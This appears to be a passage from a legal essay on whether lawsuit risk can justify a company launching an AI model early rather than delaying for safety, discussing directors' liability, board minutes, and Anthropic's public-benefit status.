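Even a hopeless lawsuit is expensive. The company may have to collect documents, pay for the directors' defense and disclose embarrassing emails. eBay's case against craigslist went through a nine-day trial, and MPower's directors waited almost a year for their case to be dismissed without a trial. A start-up with $50 million in the bank could reasonably change its plans to avoid a $15 million legal bill.

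The same legal bill would matter much less to a large developer. Suppose its board is considering the three-month delay that would cost $300 million, and its lawyers expect defending a suit to add $15 million, or 5%. Directors willing to give up $300 million for public safety would rarely change their minds over another $15 million. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company, so they would not add to its costs.

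The directors might feel differently, because they could have to pay those damages themselves if a court found bad faith. If seven directors split a $300 million judgment equally, each would owe about $43 million. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing, the expected cost is about $43,000 each, but few people would ignore even a small chance of ruin. Eisenberg used much the same reasoning to explain why courts are lenient with directors.

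Directors can reduce that risk with little effort, though, by keeping an honest record of their reasons, as Board A did. A lawyer who worries about a delay can suggest better minutes before advising the board to launch.

Launching too early also carries legal risks, and a cautious lawyer should warn the directors about those. A lawyer who warns only about the danger of earning too little is being selective.

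Anthropic would have particular trouble claiming that the law left it no choice. Its general counsel said publicly in 2024 that PBC status would make it harder for shareholders to sue if the board put safety ahead of profit. The company then refused the Pentagon's terms and restricted Mythos in the first half of 2026, before the reassuring July ruling in *Drakes Landing*, when the law was less certain than it is now.

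A smaller or more conventional company might have a better case if it can show that legal advice changed its decision. The most useful evidence would be a pre-launch memo in which its lawyers said that a delay would be unlawful or too risky. Companies seldom publish such memos, because they can lose the right to keep related legal advice confidential if they do. If an executive mentions the law only after the launch and produces no such advice, people have only the executive's word that the law affected the decision.
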